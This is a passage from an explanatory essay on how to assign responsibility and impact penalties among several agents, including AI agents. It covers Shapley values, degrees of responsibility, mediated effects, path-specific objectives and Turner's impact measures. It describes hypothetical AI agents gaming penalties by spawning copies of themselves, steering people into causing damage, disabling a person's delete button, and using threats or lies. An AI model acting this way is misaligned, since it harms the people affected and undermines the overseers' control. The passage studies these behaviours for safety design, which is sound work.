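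There is better evidence that the agents achieved more together than they could have alone. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to get information for the others. METR cautions that it's difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the investigators expect some errors remain.

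Nearly all the agents ran on one of two models, so they were less independent than Parfit's two killers. Removing one agent from the list is a poor guide to what OpenAI could have changed, because isolating the agents properly, training the models differently or stopping the runs would each have affected hundreds of agents at once.

### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

Jiang and Naumov hold an agent responsible for a bad outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap occurs when a bad outcome happens and no agent meets that standard, and diffusion of responsibility occurs when more than one does. The database example has a gap under overdetermination and preemption, and diffusion under joint necessity.

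One common way to close a responsibility gap is to have the agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a salsa team that must send a woman and a man in the same color to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles dress separately and arrive in red, white and blue, so the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had dressed first, either man could have copied her, so both would be responsible. If the men had dressed first, Ann alone would be responsible, because she could have matched one of them whatever they wore.

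Having the members act in turn doesn't always close the gap. In the clemency case, the gap remains whether the board or the governor decides first. It also remains when two agents can each delete the records, because the first can't stop the second, and by the time the second acts the records are already gone.

In earlier work, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied decisions made in several rounds, with all agents acting at the same time in each round. They proved that if everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps only if, on every path the decision can take, some agent at some point can settle the outcome either way, much like a dictator. Jiang and Naumov show that other gap-free procedures exist when agents take turns.

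Checking a procedure for gaps and diffusion is difficult. The check is fast if a table lists the outcome of every combination of actions, but the table doubles in size with each agent that makes a yes-or-no choice. For 1,200 agents it would have 2¹²⁰⁰ entries. Jiang and Naumov therefore consider procedures written as compact logical formulas. A procedure has no gaps if *for every* bad outcome *there is* an agent with an alternative action that would prevent it *for every* response by those who act later. Problems with this three-layer form are called Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that this one is as hard as any of them. Ruling out diffusion takes only two layers (Π₂). Ruling out both at once also takes only two, which is surprising because it includes checking for gaps.

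A designer can avoid the search by building the procedure so that a gap can't arise. For example, the database could hold every deletion for five minutes and let a named administrator cancel it. The administrator acts last and can always save the records, so someone is always responsible for a loss. Under overdetermination, only the administrator would be responsible, because neither A nor B could have guaranteed that the records survived. Under joint necessity, A and B would be responsible as well.

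## Full credit or a share for jointly necessary contributions

Suppose B is a person in the joint-necessity version. The AI agent A asks to delete the 100 records and confirms the request. B reads the request and clicks "confirm" too, and the database deletes the records.

Full-counterfactual accounting assigns each contributor the whole difference its contribution made, even if the amounts add up to more than the total. A and B each get 100, for a sum of twice the loss. Share-of-total accounting divides the outcome among the contributors so that the shares add up to the total. The two confirmations are alike, so A and B get 50 each.

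The best argument for full credit is that it describes the choice each of them faced. Given that A was going to confirm, B's click lost the owner 100 records, and a score of 50 would understate what B could have prevented. Full credit also doesn't depend on who else is counted. The deletion needed an engineer to write the confirmation feature and a manager to give A access. If we count those two, B's share falls from 50 to 25 although nothing about B's click has changed, while B's full-counterfactual score stays at 100.

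The best argument for shares is that the contributors' scores eventually have to be added up, and full scores would total more than the actual loss or gain. If each record is worth $100, the owner has lost $10,000. Billing A's operator and B's employer $10,000 each would leave her with a profit of $10,000. Likewise, a company that paid each of ten indispensable employees the full value of their project would pay ten times what the project was worth.

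Full credit and shares mostly serve different purposes, which is a common reply to the conflict between them. Full credit is for deciding what to do next, and shares are for dividing a bill or a reward. But the two purposes are hard to keep separate in practice, because people who know how they will be billed act accordingly. Like a bill, an impact penalty is assigned for an outcome, but its only purpose is to change what the AI does.

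### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued against using each person's share of a joint outcome to decide how to act, an approach he called "the share-of-the-total view". Carter, in *Dilemmas*, introduces the view with the example of two friends who save 100 lives together. On this view, each gets credit for 50.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a flood has trapped 100 miners in a shaft. If you and three other people stand on a platform, your combined weight will raise a lift and save them all. You could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, and a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view you should join. But 110 people live if you go elsewhere, and only 100 if you join.

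In the Second Rescue Mission, 100 people will die unless you and the three others all take part, and nobody can take your place. Your alternative is to save 50 people by yourself. On the share view, you should save the 50, because your share of the 100 would be only 25. If you do, 50 people live instead of 100.

Dividing credit into shares gives the wrong answer in the First Rescue Mission because it leaves out the fifth rescuer, and in the Second because it leaves out the fact that the others can save no one without you. Full-counterfactual accounting gives the right answer in both, since your joining saves no additional lives in the First Mission and 100 in the Second. It also credits each of the four rescuers in the Second Mission with 100 lives, or 400 in total, which Parfit's argument requires us to accept.

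Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and he thought the same about benefits. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston argues that this commits Parfit to the idea that merely taking part can matter morally, which is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares. In the First Rescue Mission, standing on the platform makes you one of four people who together save 100, yet you shouldn't stand there. One reply is to compare whole sets of acts. The set in which the other four raise the lift and you go elsewhere saves 110 people, so it is the better set to belong to.

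### Funders who claim the same success

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, have argued about full credit for years. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who measures the good you achieve by the difference between what happens because of your actions and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a local group holds an event, and a guest signs a pledge that a charity promotes and then donates $10,000. If each step was necessary, the group, the charity and the guest can each truthfully report $10,000 by this measure, for a total of $30,000.

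*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends such totals. If two of three judges vote for you in a debate, you and those two judges are each counterfactually responsible for your victory. Nobody finds it odd that three people can each say this about one victory. On this view, the totals are misleading only if someone adds them up and treats the sum as the amount of good done.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, thinks counterfactual impact gives unintuitive results whenever there are several stakeholders. For example, a project costs $2 million and saves 100 lives, but would save nobody with half the money. Two funders contribute $1 million each, and each reports that it saved 100 lives at $10,000 per life, although the project cost $20,000 per life. Each funder could instead have spent its million on a smaller project that saves 80 lives, at $12,500 per life. Going by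 its own report, each funder prefers the joint project, but the two smaller projects would have saved 160 lives in total.

A defender of full credit can answer that the funders miscalculated. If one had withdrawn, the other would also have moved its million to a smaller project, so joining saved 60 fewer lives than withdrawing would have. This calculation is right if the other funder can still move its money. If the other has already committed its money, withdrawing would save 80 lives and lose 100, so full credit correctly implies that the first funder should stay. If both decide at the same time and each expects the other to join, both will join, and each will be right about the effect of its own million, but together they will save 60 fewer lives than they could have.

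Shares lead to the right choice when both funders can move, since 50 is less than 80, but to the wrong one when one funder is already committed, as in the Second Rescue Mission. Whichever score they use, the funders still need to compare the group effect of each plan, meaning what they would achieve together under it.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a related problem with how effective altruists assess charities. The usual methods assume that benefits vary smoothly with the resources a charity receives, but in many settings they don't. The joint project is an extreme case because the first million buys nothing on its own.

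### A degree of responsibility

Actual causation is usually a yes-or-no matter, so it can't distinguish someone who cast the deciding vote from someone who voted with a landslide. To do this, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one.

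Suppose 11 people vote for one of two candidates. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six is pivotal because changing that vote alone would have changed the outcome, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. If the winner gets 10 votes to 1, a supporter becomes pivotal only after four other supporters switch, which makes the vote 6–5. The degree is then 1/5. After an 11–0 vote it is 1/6. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

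These degrees don't add up to 1. The degrees of the winner's supporters total 6 after the close vote and 2 after the 10–1 vote. In the database example, the degree matches full credit in one version and equal shares in another.

| Version | A's degree | B's degree |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Joint necessity | 1 | 1 |
| Overdetermination | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Preemption | 1/2 or 1 | 0 |

The preemption row has two values for A because A's degree depends on which changes we allow. Chockler and Halpern work through the case of Suzy and Billy, whose rocks correspond to A's command and B's job. If we hold fixed that B's job deleted nothing, removing A's command saves the records. B's job really did delete nothing, so holding this fixed changes no variables, k = 0, and A's degree is 1. But Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding unreasonable suppositions, and a job that fails on a full table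 may be one. Then we must suppose that B never scheduled the job, which is one change, and A's degree is 1/2. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, takes k to be the size of the smallest witness. The fact that B's job deleted nothing is a witness of size one, so A's degree is again 1/2.

There is also disagreement about whether the degree of responsibility applies to Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. Sardianos and colleagues, who designed HANSARD, conclude that it doesn't, because the number k counts variables set to values they never had, and under the 2015 definition there aren't any. They report the size of the witness separately and don't call it a degree of responsibility.

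In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for auditing accidents among machines under AI control. They keep the degree of responsibility, calculating it as 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and the witness. Under the 2015 definition, any five of the ten winning votes are a cause of the 10–1 victory, with an empty witness, so each of the ten voters gets 1/5, as before. In the overdetermined case, the cause is the pair of commands, so each agent gets 1/2. In the preempted case, the cause is A's command and the witness is one fact about B's job, so A gets 1/2.

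The dispute is partly about words. Sardianos and colleagues are right that the original count would give every one-variable cause a degree of 1, but Du and Chen use a different count that usually gives the same results. In the preemption version, their count agrees with only one of the two original answers. That answer seems low for an agent whose command destroyed every record because the degree measures how much else would have had to be different for the act to matter. Du and Chen warn that their degrees are not shares of the outcome.

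The degree also ignores how large each contribution was. Halpern, in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. Both vote for the winner, and each may split their votes. The larger voter's degree is 1 and the smaller voter's is 1/2. The smaller voter would still get 1/2 if they had one vote and the other had a thousand. Halpern considers counting how many of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's votes would make the smaller voter pivotal. Three would, which gives the smaller voter 3/8.

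Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if B thought it equally likely that the database needed both confirmations and that either would be enough, B's degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 3/4. If B believed that the button only archived the records, B's degree of blame is 0, although a court might ask what B would have believed after reading the warning.

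### Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

Equal shares are easy to defend when two people click the same button, but contributions are often unequal. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953) proposed a general way to divide what a group achieves together. His method hypothetically removes the agents one at a time and credits each with the loss that its removal prevents at that point. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of removal, and two agents have only two possible orders.

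| Version | Records saved by removing A, then B | Records saved by removing B, then A | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100, then 0 | 0, then 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Joint necessity | 100, then 0 | 100, then 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Overdetermination | 0, then 100 | 0, then 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Preemption | 0, then 100 | 0, then 100 | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley value assigns 50 lost records to each agent in all three versions that involve both, so it avoids the zeros of the but-for test and the sum of 200. But it uses the same removal figures as the but-for test, so it assigns 50 lost records to B even under preemption, where B's job deleted nothing.

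*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. It cites Young's 1985 theorem, which proves that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the individual amounts add up to the group's total, interchangeable agents get the same amount, and an agent whose contributions to every group are at least as large in one case as in another gets at least as much in the first case. Anyone who accepts these conditions and still objects to B's 50 must object to the figures used to calculate it. If we hold fixed that B's job deleted nothing, as Halpern's definition allows, removing A saves 100 and removing B saves 0, whichever is removed first. The Shapley values are then 100 for A and 0 for B.

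Others have applied the method to AI agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) contrasts its setting, where outcomes can depend on chance, with an earlier Shapley-based method that assumes they don't. HANSARD divides the total harm by Shapley value but reports the causes separately. B's 50 would therefore appear next to a finding that B's job was not a cause, and a reader would have to know which of the two to use.

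Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a problem that matters more for training. They measure blame by how much better the agents could have done. With the Shapley value, an agent's blame can rise when it behaves better while everyone else behaves the same, which can't happen with full credit.

Suppose a disk with 100 records is failing. A can try to copy all of them, which works only if B approves more storage. A can instead copy 20 records into the space A already has. B is away and won't approve more storage, so trying the full copy would save no records, while the small copy would save 20.

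- If A attempts the full copy, improving A's choice first would save 20 records, and improving A's choice after B's would add nothing, because B's approval alone would make the copy work. A's Shapley blame is the average, 10.
- If A makes the small copy, A is already doing the best it can without B, so improving its choice first adds nothing. Improving it after B's would save the other 80. A's Shapley blame is 40.

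A is blamed four times as much for the action that saved more records. Under full credit, A's blame would be 20 for the full copy and 0 for the small one, so an agent trained to reduce its blame would make the small copy.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also examined the Banzhaf index, which gives every group of other agents equal weight instead of averaging over orders. Its shares need not add up to the total harm. If a deletion needs two confirmations out of three and all three agents confirm, the index gives each of them 50, which adds up to 150. Another of their methods assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have prevented. When both agents' contributions were necessary, this method distributes the whole 100 but doesn't determine the split. When either agent's contribution would have been enough, neither agent alone could have prevented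 any of the harm, so both get 0. Their simulations suggest that methods that assign more blame in total are usually also more sensitive to mistakes about how the agents behave.

### Partial causes and full liability

Philosophers disagree about whether one cause can contribute more than another. In a 2018 survey of work on degrees of causation, Alex Kaiserman separates two families of measures. Dependence measures treat causes as difference-makers, so each confirmation in the joint-necessity version counts fully. Production measures treat causes as jointly sufficient for the outcome, so each confirmation supplies half of what the database needed, which fits a division of 50 each.

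Sara Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017) that the causal concepts we use in moral assessment conflict with each other, and that leading theories of causation miss the differences that matter for judging people. Suppose B knows the same facts and clicks the same button whether two people must confirm or ten. B's proportion is 1/2 with two people and 1/10 with ten. If responsibility followed the proportion, B would be five times as responsible with two, because of how somebody else had configured the database.

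Courts in many places use both kinds of accounting, one after the other. When two wrongdoers cause a single loss that can't be divided, joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole amount from either, but only once. Whoever pays can then claim a share of the payment, called contribution, from the other. If the 100 records are worth $10,000, the owner can collect $10,000 from the company that operates A. The company can then try to recover $5,000 from B, or some other share if a court finds one side was more at fault.

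Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full loss from any of the wrongdoers, who can then recover the others' shares from them. This matters when one of them can't pay. If B has no money, A's operator bears the whole loss. Under purely several liability, in which each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the owner would lose $5,000. Many American states have moved partly in that direction, because joint and several liability can make a defendant with a small share of the fault pay for everyone.

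### Penalties as contributors multiply

A court has to make the payments add up, because the money comes from one person and goes to another. An AI designer is free of this constraint, since penalty points can be created freely and nobody collects them. That freedom is useful because exact division tends to weaken incentives. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that, in general, no rule that divides exactly what a team produces gives every member the right incentive to contribute.

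The table gives each agent's penalty, in records, with n agents instead of two. In the preemption column, A deletes the records and the other n − 1 agents have jobs scheduled for later.

| Scheme | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-counterfactual | 100 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 100/n each | 100/n each | 100/n each |
| Degree of responsibility, unchanged facts cost nothing | 100 each | 100/n each | A 100, others 0 |
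| Degree of responsibility, Audita's count | 100 each | 100/n each | A 100/n, others 0 |
| Causes and parts of causes | 100 each | 100 each | A 100, others 0 |

Take the earlier penalty of 0.5 points per record, and suppose the deletion frees storage worth 10 points and each agent's reward is the full 10. When every agent's confirmation is necessary, full credit gives each agent 10 − 50 = −40, however many there are, so they all refuse. Under the Shapley value, each agent's penalty is 50/n. With six agents that is about 8.3, so each gains about 1.7 by confirming, and together they destroy records worth 50 points to free storage worth 10.

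The error comes from giving each agent the whole reward but only part of the penalty. This reverses the earlier case, in which two agents divided the reward but not the penalty. If the designers divide both, each of the six agents gets (10 − 50)/6, which is negative, so they refuse, as they also do if the designers divide neither.

Dividing both still fails when one agent has something else to do. Suppose four agents must all confirm a request, and A has time either to check and refuse it or to rescue 30 records from another table on its own. Refusing would save 100 records, but A's share of that is only 25, so A rescues the 30. This is the Second Rescue Mission with records in place of miners. With full credit, A correctly refuses. Full credit can still mislead agents in the funders' position, when all of them have something better to do and none can leave alone.

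Redundancy reverses the ranking of the schemes. If ten agents could each delete the records alone, full credit gives every agent 0. The Shapley value and both versions of the degree give each agent 10 records, or 5 points. This is less than the reward of 10 points, so each agent deletes the records. The shares still add up to 100 records, but none is large enough to deter an agent. Under preemption, A's penalty by Audita's count also shrinks as more backup jobs are scheduled behind it, even though A does all the deleting. Only the penalty on causes and parts of causes stays at 100 records for every agent whose command takes effect.

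An AI that can start copies of itself could exploit any scheme that divides by n. With the reward of 10, A would not delete the records alone, but if it starts five copies and all six send the command at once, each is penalized 8.3 and comes out ahead. In a milder version, an agent splits its command across several messages. Du and Chen guard against this by grouping messages from the same author before they calculate the degree. But copies that sign their messages under separate identities would count as separate agents, unless the designers decide in advance that an AI and everything it starts are one contributor.

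## Effects that pass through another person's decision

An AI can involve another agent in a deletion without using copies of itself, by persuading a person to do the deleting. Suppose an AI recommends that a person delete some records, and the person does. The AI did not delete the records itself, but the person might have kept them without the recommendation.

An AI's mediated effect is the part of its effect that passes through another agent's decision, and its direct effect is the rest. An impact penalty that covers both gives the AI a reason to control how people react, while one that covers only direct effects gives it a reason to act through people.

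### One file, two ways to lose it

Suppose the 100 records are in one file. A's cleanup routine compresses the file with a faulty tool that ruins it half the time, and sends B, a person, a message recommending deletion. B decides without opening the file. B would delete it 20 percent of the time without the message and 60 percent of the time with it, and a deletion loses the records whether or not the tool ruined the file.

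If A does nothing, the average loss is 20 records. If A runs the routine, B deletes the file 60 percent of the time and the tool ruins it in half of the remaining cases, so the average loss is 60 + 20 = 80. The routine's total effect is the difference, 60 records.

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) divides such totals by supposing that A does one thing while B decides as if A had done another. Let L(x, m) be the average loss when A does x and B decides as if A had done m, where 1 means running the routine and 0 means doing nothing.

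- L(0, 0) = 20.
- L(1, 0) = 60. The tool runs, but B decides as if no message had arrived. B deletes the file 20 percent of the time, and the tool ruins half of the other 80 percent.
- L(0, 1) = 60. The tool never runs, but B decides as if the message had arrived.
- L(1, 1) = 80.

*Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) restates Pearl's definitions of natural direct and indirect effects. Under these definitions, the natural direct effect is L(1, 0) − L(0, 0) = 40, and the natural indirect effect, which is the mediated part, is L(0, 1) − L(0, 0) = 40. They add up to 80, which is 20 more than the total effect.

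The extra 20 comes from cases where the tool and the message would each have been enough. The table shows how often each combination occurs, in percent, assuming that the tool's failures are unrelated to B and that the message never dissuades B from deleting.

| What B would do | Tool ruins the file | Tool leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it with or without the message | 10 | 10 |
| Delete it only after the message | 20 | 20 |
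| Keep it either way | 20 | 20 |

The direct effect covers every ruined file that B would have kept without the message (20 in the middle row and 20 in the bottom row). The mediated effect covers the whole middle row, so both effects include the 20 files that the tool ruined and the message persuaded B to delete.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) avoids the overlap by measuring the mediated effect with the tool already running, as L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) = 20, so that the two parts add up to 60. But we could just as well keep the mediated effect at 40 and measure the direct effect with the message already sent, as L(1, 1) − L(0, 1) = 20. So A's operator could truthfully report that a third of the loss went through B's decision, and B could truthfully put the share at two-thirds.

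A different approach holds B's decision fixed for everyone, which gives the controlled direct effect. If an administrator disables B's delete button, the routine costs 50 records. If B always deletes the file, the routine costs nothing. Pearl noted that the mediated effect has no such version. We can block the route through B by holding B's decision constant, but there is nothing to hold constant that would block the direct route. (In this example we could keep the file intact by disabling the tool, because the model describes the direct route in enough detail.)

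### What the data can show

The total effect is the easiest to estimate. The operator can toss a coin each day to decide whether A runs the routine, then compare the average losses on days with and without it. Without the coin toss, something like an old disk that is both full and failing might make A run the routine and also destroy files.

The same experiment can give the direct effect if we compare days on which B made the same decision. The routine raises the average loss from 0 to 50 when B keeps the file, and leaves it at 100 when B deletes it. B keeps the file 80 percent of the time without the message, so the direct effect is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40. But the coin toss doesn't randomize B's decision. If B tends to delete files from failing disks, the files B keeps are unusually safe, and the comparison is biased unless the data include the state of the disk.

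Better records don't always solve the problem. A further condition is that A's act must not change anything that influences both B's decision and the loss. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that this condition is necessary in most settings, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains it for direct and mediated effects.

Suppose A sends no message, but B inspects each file and deletes the ruined ones. Disk faults ruin 30 percent of the files if A does nothing, and 50 percent are ruined if A runs the tool. To find the direct effect, we need to know how many files the owner would lose if A ran the tool while B decided as if A hadn't.

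- The tool may ruin the same 30 percent as the disk faults and another 20 percent. The owner would then lose 50 percent, so the direct effect is 20 records.
- The tool may instead move files off the faulty part of the disk, which saves those 30 percent, and ruin a different 50 percent. B would delete the 30 percent and the tool would ruin the 50 percent, so the owner would lose 80 percent. The direct effect is 50 records.

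In both cases, the data show a 30 percent loss without the tool and a 50 percent loss with it. Nobody can observe the same file both with and without the tool, so more data wouldn't help distinguish the cases.

The cleanup routine is easier to study because the tool and the message are separate acts. The operator can run the tool without sending the message, which gives a loss of 60 and a direct effect of 40. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if we can say how to carry out such an intervention in practice. When B deletes the file because it is ruined, the operator has no message to withhold.

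### Rewarding an AI along some paths only

A path-specific effect generalizes the direct effect to any chosen set of causal routes. A's actual act operates along those routes, while every other route behaves as if A had taken a default action. The direct harm that Richens and his coauthors calculated for the stolen golf clubs is path-specific because it leaves out the route through the second thief.

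Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed training AI systems on effects of this kind. They call parts of the world delicate if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method calculates the AI's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under the default action, so the AI gains nothing by influencing it. Unlike impact penalties, which try to stop an AI from changing things, this method only removes the reason to change them, so the AI may still change them as a side effect.

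In the first experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it counts the short way as worth nothing and takes the long way.

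When Farquhar and his coauthors made one action in ten random, the agent sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility useful, since the person is in the river anyway, but it means the agent gains reward from its own accidents.

In their second experiment, Farquhar and his coauthors simulated systems that recommend articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method therefore needs the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that behavior not aimed at changing it rarely does harm. The researchers acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

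In the database example, suppose A earns 10 points whenever the file is gone. Sending the message without running the tool raises the chance of that by 40 percentage points, so the message is worth 4 points to A. If the designers treat B's decision as delicate, the message is worth nothing, so A has no reason to persuade B or to give B good advice. That would be a poor way to train an adviser. The recommendation experiment avoided this problem by treating users' preferences as delicate but not their clicks. A designer who wants B to benefit from advice must likewise decide which ways of influencing B should earn A points.

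### When the other agent keeps reacting

In the file example, B decides only once, but people who supervise an AI may make many decisions, each affecting what the AI does next. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) studied an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override each recommendation.

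Suppose the AI chose treatment C and the patient died, and an investigator finds that choosing treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E may be the better drug, or choosing E might have led the clinician to take over and choose something better still. In the second case, the finding is weak evidence about the AI's choice of drug.

An ordinary path-specific effect doesn't separate effects that pass through the clinician's decision from those that don't very well. If the clinician sees E while the patient receives C, the effect is zero for a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over only when the patient becomes critical, even if E would have changed when the patient became critical. If E reaches the patient too, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

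The agent-specific effect compares three scenarios.

1. The AI chooses E, and we record everything the clinician goes on to do.
2. The AI chooses C, and events unfold as they actually did.
3. The AI does exactly what it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the first scenario.

The clinician-specific effect of E is the difference in outcome between the third scenario and the second. Using a patient simulator, Triantafyllou and colleagues identified alternative actions that would have made failed treatments succeed at least 80 percent of the time. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly often, nearly 40 percent of the AI's actions in this group also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The effect fell as trust rose, as expected when a clinician overrides the AI less.

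The clinician was also a trained program, so these figures aren't evidence about hospitals. The method also assumes that the possible results have a fixed order and that a higher random draw never gives a lower result, whatever the treatment. In a separate test where the correct answers were known, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), divides an action's total effect between later changes in the environment and agents' responses, then divides the agents' part among the individual agents.

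### Turner's three versions

In 2018, Turner tried to design a penalty that would cover only an AI's own effects. His earlier measure had penalized any change not on an approved list, no matter who made it, so an AI had a reason to stop other people from breaking vases. He built the replacement in three stages, which differ in how they treat the human.

In the one-off version, A and B each act once. A compares a forecast of what happens if it acts with a forecast of what happens if it does nothing. B has no time to react, so it does the same thing in both forecasts, and the comparison isolates A's effects.

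In the stationary version, A and B act many times, but no action changes which options are available later or what those options do. B can now react to A, so the simple comparison would penalize A for B's reactions. Turner solves this by having B react in both forecasts as if B had seen A carry out its plan, even though A does nothing in one of them.

For the cleanup routine, this comparison is L(1, 1) − L(0, 1), or 20 records, which is the direct effect with the message already sent. If A runs the tool without sending the message, the penalty covers 40 records. Sending the message therefore halves A's penalty for its own faulty tool, because B then deletes many of the files that the tool ruined. It also raises the total loss from 60 to 80 records.

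The iterative version allows A's actions to change B's options. Suppose A pushes a vase to the left, and B decides to smash it there. In the stationary forecast, B would swing at a place where the vase never was, so no vase would break, and A would be penalized for B's decision. To avoid this, Turner used the step-by-step pairs of forecasts that he also used against the asteroid objection. By the time B smashes the vase, both forecasts include A's earlier push.

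Turner requires that an effect also occur under the full plan, so A is not penalized for damage that never happens. Without this rule, an AI that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for breaking it, because nobody catches the vase in the forecast that stops after the push. The number of forecasts grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people involved.

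One commenter objected that the method ignores delayed effects, as a stepwise baseline does with a vase on a conveyor belt. Penalizing the AI for putting a vase on a belt wouldn't work either, because in a vase factory the belt may carry it to the next stage of production. The AI would have to know what each belt does, and it could still hide damage in long chains of events that are hard to model.

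Turner agreed that the post as written had this problem. His fix resembles an inaction rollout, since both forecasts continue indefinitely after each step.

This fix makes B's reactions harder to exclude. A forecast that runs long enough to show the belt breaking the vase will also show B walking over and smashing it. To penalize A only for the belt's effect, the AI has to count what belts do and exclude what people choose, so someone has to tell it which things are agents. Suppose A labels a file of 100 records "old". A is penalized for all 100 if a script deletes every file with that label, but for none if a person reads the label and deletes the file. If another AI reads the label and deletes the file, the penalty depends on whether the designers classified that AI as an agent.

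### Restraining people or working through them

Turner concluded that impact measures face a trade-off. If a measure penalizes an AI for other people's reactions, the AI becomes clingy, meaning that it has a reason to restrain those people. If the measure doesn't, the AI can scapegoat by getting people to cause damage that it would be penalized for causing itself.

In the file example, a penalty on the direct effect leads to scapegoating. A still gains 4 points by sending the message and loses 0.5 for each record counted in its penalty. If the penalty is on the total effect, A would lose 20 points by sending the message, so it stays silent, but if the penalty is on the direct effect, A loses nothing and sends it.

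To illustrate clinginess, suppose A earns 10 points for publishing an accurate report on disk use, and reading it raises the chance that B deletes the file from 20 to 60 percent. A penalty on the total effect subtracts 20 points, so A doesn't publish. If the penalty counts only losses, A can also disable B's delete button before publishing and keep all 10 points. If the penalty counts gains as well, A does best by publishing and blocking two out of every three of B's attempts, which keeps the chance of deletion at 20 percent.

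A commenter gave a starker example, in which an AI finds a cure for cancer and keeps it secret because telling people would have the side effect of curing them. Another commenter thought clinginess might be less of a danger than Turner feared, because preventing people from acting is a large effect, so a good measure might discourage the AI from influencing people at all. That depends on whether the measure includes people's freedom to act. In the example with B's button, the penalty counts only records, so A receives no penalty for disabling the button.

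The baseline also affects when the AI has a reason to restrain people. Under a stepwise baseline, B's reactions become part of the baseline once A has published the report, so A gains nothing by stopping B afterwards. But if the forecasts include those reactions, A still has a reason beforehand to choose actions that provoke less reaction. One participant in the discussion considered this desirable, because the same feature stops an AI from hiding damage in long chains of events. Turner replied that the AI might constrain people in advance, as tightly as it could.

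### Threats, lies and ordinary advice

An intermediate rule would penalize A for some of B's reactions but not others. It would have to distinguish between cases like those in the table, where A runs no tool and only sends a message. The first two columns give the percent chance that B deletes the file, and the last two give A's effect, measured in records.

| A's message | Without it | With it | Direct effect | Total effect |
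|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to publish B's private emails | 20 | 95 | 0 | 75 |
| False claim that a backup exists | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| True report that nobody uses the file | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Threat to a B who had already decided to delete | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The lie and the honest report have the same effects, so a rule that uses only these numbers cannot distinguish them. Halving the penalty for mediated effects would reduce it for both. Penalizing A only when its message makes deletion nearly certain would penalize the threat, but it would also miss the lie and penalize an unusually good argument.

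The rule could depend on whether the message is true. This would cover the false claim about the backup. It would not cover the threat, because A may really intend to publish the emails, or an accurate report that leaves out the one fact that would have changed B's mind.

A more promising rule compares B's decision with the one B would have made knowing everything A knows. B would know that there is no backup and would delete the file only 20 percent of the time, so A is penalized for the other 40 records. A is not penalized for the honest report if the facts it leaves out wouldn't have changed B's decision. The rule needs a detailed model of B, and it fails on coercion because a fully informed B would still give in to the threat.

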